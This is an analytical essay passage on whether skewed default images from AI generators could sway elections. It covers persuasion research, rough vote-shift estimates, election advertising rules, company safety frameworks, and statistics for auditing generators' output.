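Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections, mainly because mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. Spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, so one more batch of pictures competes with a vast amount of other material. They cite a review of consumer advertising in which a 1% increase in spending raised sales by only about 0.1%. They also argue that the limit on influence is attention, not the supply of content, and that people who consume misinformation mostly go looking for it.

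They also doubt that repetition works outside the laboratory. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans came to believe them more and Democrats less, and the illusory truth effect disappears if people distrust the source. The record from 2024 also supports their view, since the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

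Some of these arguments apply less well to skewed pictures than to fake news. People who distrust vaccines search for articles that agree with them, but pupils don't search for slides that show engineers as men. Simon and Altay also doubt that flooding works, because most people rely on a few sources they trust. A skewed default in a popular image generator would reach people through those sources, since a teacher or local newspaper can use the generator in good faith. The argument about mass persuasion still applies fully, because it depends on how hard it is to change political attitudes, not on how the content reaches people.

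Others think such reassurance is premature. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, published midway through the 2024 election year, warned against "a false sense of security". Critics can also point to close contests, weakly held beliefs and the lack of an opponent.

Close elections are common enough for small effects to matter. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. Even the low scenario's 0.025 percentage points would have been 1,500 people, enough to reverse the result. But in a race that close, almost any other influence, such as heavy rain in one county, would also have been enough, and a propagandist can seldom know in advance which races will be that close.

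A better measure is how much the pictures raise a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose that without them the candidate would finish somewhere between ten points behind and ten points ahead, with every margin equally likely. Each convert adds one vote and takes one from the opponent, so the low scenario improves the margin by 0.05 points and the high one by 2.4 points. The possible margins cover 20 points, so the chance of winning rises by

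0.05 / 20 = 0.25 percentage points (low)  or  2.4 / 20 = 12 percentage points (high).

A twelve-point gain would be alarming, but the high scenario fits elections poorly because voters know the parties and the other side responds. If reach and persistence are high, but the shift is one point and competition is at its usual level, the net shift is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. That raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. A campaign would happily pay for that, but it wouldn't upend democracy.

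Experiments support the point about weakly held beliefs well, since images shifted views of obscure trades and unknown candidates far more than views of familiar ones. Its political importance is less clear. A belief is often weak because little depends on it, and views of an obscure trade rarely affect elections. The risk is greater in local decisions, such as whether to demolish a district that most of a city's residents have never visited, because pictures may be most of what they know about it.

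The best reason to worry about subtle skews in a generator's default images is that nobody campaigns against them. Talarico could answer the fake videos because he could see them and they named him, but nobody buys airtime to answer a generator that draws one region a little shabbier than it is. Residents and official statistics can contradict the pictures, but viewers see the pictures more often. Still, the lack of a competing frame only roughly doubles an effect, so a tiny effect stays small.

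Skewed pictures could also do harm without persuading anyone. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School thinks AI is adding to Americans' loss of faith in institutions to tell them what is true, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A subtle skew would not do this damage while it stayed hidden, but if people discovered it, they might start to doubt ordinary pictures too.

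Simon and Altay are probably right about national elections between familiar candidates, where all the measured inputs imply a shift of a fraction of a point. Their case is weaker for uncontested subjects that people know mainly through pictures, because the research they rely on is mostly about campaigns with an opponent.

### What the rules cover

At least 29 U.S. states restrict AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne. In most of them, a sponsor has to label an advertisement only if it shows candidates doing or saying something they did not, so AI-generated images of invented citizens or run-down streets need no label. Many of the rules also apply only to material intended to harm a candidate, or only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election.

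Labels seem to make viewers warier of the advertisements that carry them. In research by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, adding an AI disclaimer to a video made voters trust its content less. This effect was stronger than most experiments on labelled pictures and texts have found, perhaps because the disclaimers were on videos.

The companies' own safeguards also target fakes. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, tested six image generators on requests for election disinformation and repeated the tests in the autumn. Only one company had made real improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). Earlier tests had included requests for images of election workers stuffing ballot boxes. A generator that refused every such request could still show a skew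 in the kinds of people it depicts when asked for "a voter".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering skew. The July 2025 version, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. It describes the risk as a strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Deliberately skewing a model's default output would arguably fit that description, but an accidental skew would not, because it isn't strategic. The duty also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, and many stand-alone image generators probably fall below the threshold.

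In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition addresses models that could change people's beliefs over the course of their interactions with the model, which fits chatbots much better than images people see in someone else's presentation. Neither version limits skew in images. In any case, these frameworks are poor protection against the companies themselves, because each company writes and enforces its own.

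### Counting pictures is easier than measuring viewers

Outsiders can check a generator without anyone's permission, because a skew is visible to anyone who generates enough pictures and counts. Suppose that half of a generator's pictures used to show some trait, such as litter on the pavement, and an auditor wants to know whether the share has risen to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

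n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / Δ² = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 785 pictures,

where p is the old share, Δ (delta) is the change, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. A slightly more exact calculation gives 780. Balestri's audit generated twice as many from each of two products.

Detecting a change in viewers is much harder. An effect of d = 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per group to detect, and a five-point skew would probably have an even smaller effect. By Kay and colleagues' formula, one page of such pictures would shift estimates about a familiar job by about d = 0.023, if those estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting that would take about 29,000 people per group, so waiting for proof of harm in viewers before acting on a skew would mean a long delay.

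The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the old share, tests one request and never mislabels a picture. If the auditor also has to estimate the old share from a sample, they need about 1,560 pictures from each version. A classifier that mislabels 4% of pictures shrinks the apparent rise from 5 points to 4.6, which raises the number of pictures needed from 780 to about 925.

Choosing which requests to test is a bigger problem. A company that wanted to hide a tilt could confine it to one subject, one language or one country's users, so the auditor would have to test many combinations. Testing 200 requests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold and about 2,000 pictures per request, or 400,000 in total. A well-funded group could do that, and a smaller one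 could use the usual threshold and retest the requests it flags.

Portrayal skews are harder to audit than composition skews because people disagree about how tired or shabby something looks. An auditor can partly get around this by having the same raters judge pictures of two regions, or of two candidates, without knowing what the auditor is looking for. A consistent gap between the two is informative even if people disagree about how shabby a street should look. But one region may really be shabbier, so a gap that appears after an update to the image generator is stronger evidence of a skew than one that was always there.

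Audits of a generator catch unintended skews and tilted defaults, but they don't catch a campaign that posts only the pictures that suit it. To detect that selection, auditors have to count what the campaign posts, as Geise and colleagues did. Tailored pictures are harder to audit because each viewer sees a different set and no public account shows them all. Detecting a tilt in those would take either the platform's records or many volunteers willing to share their feeds.
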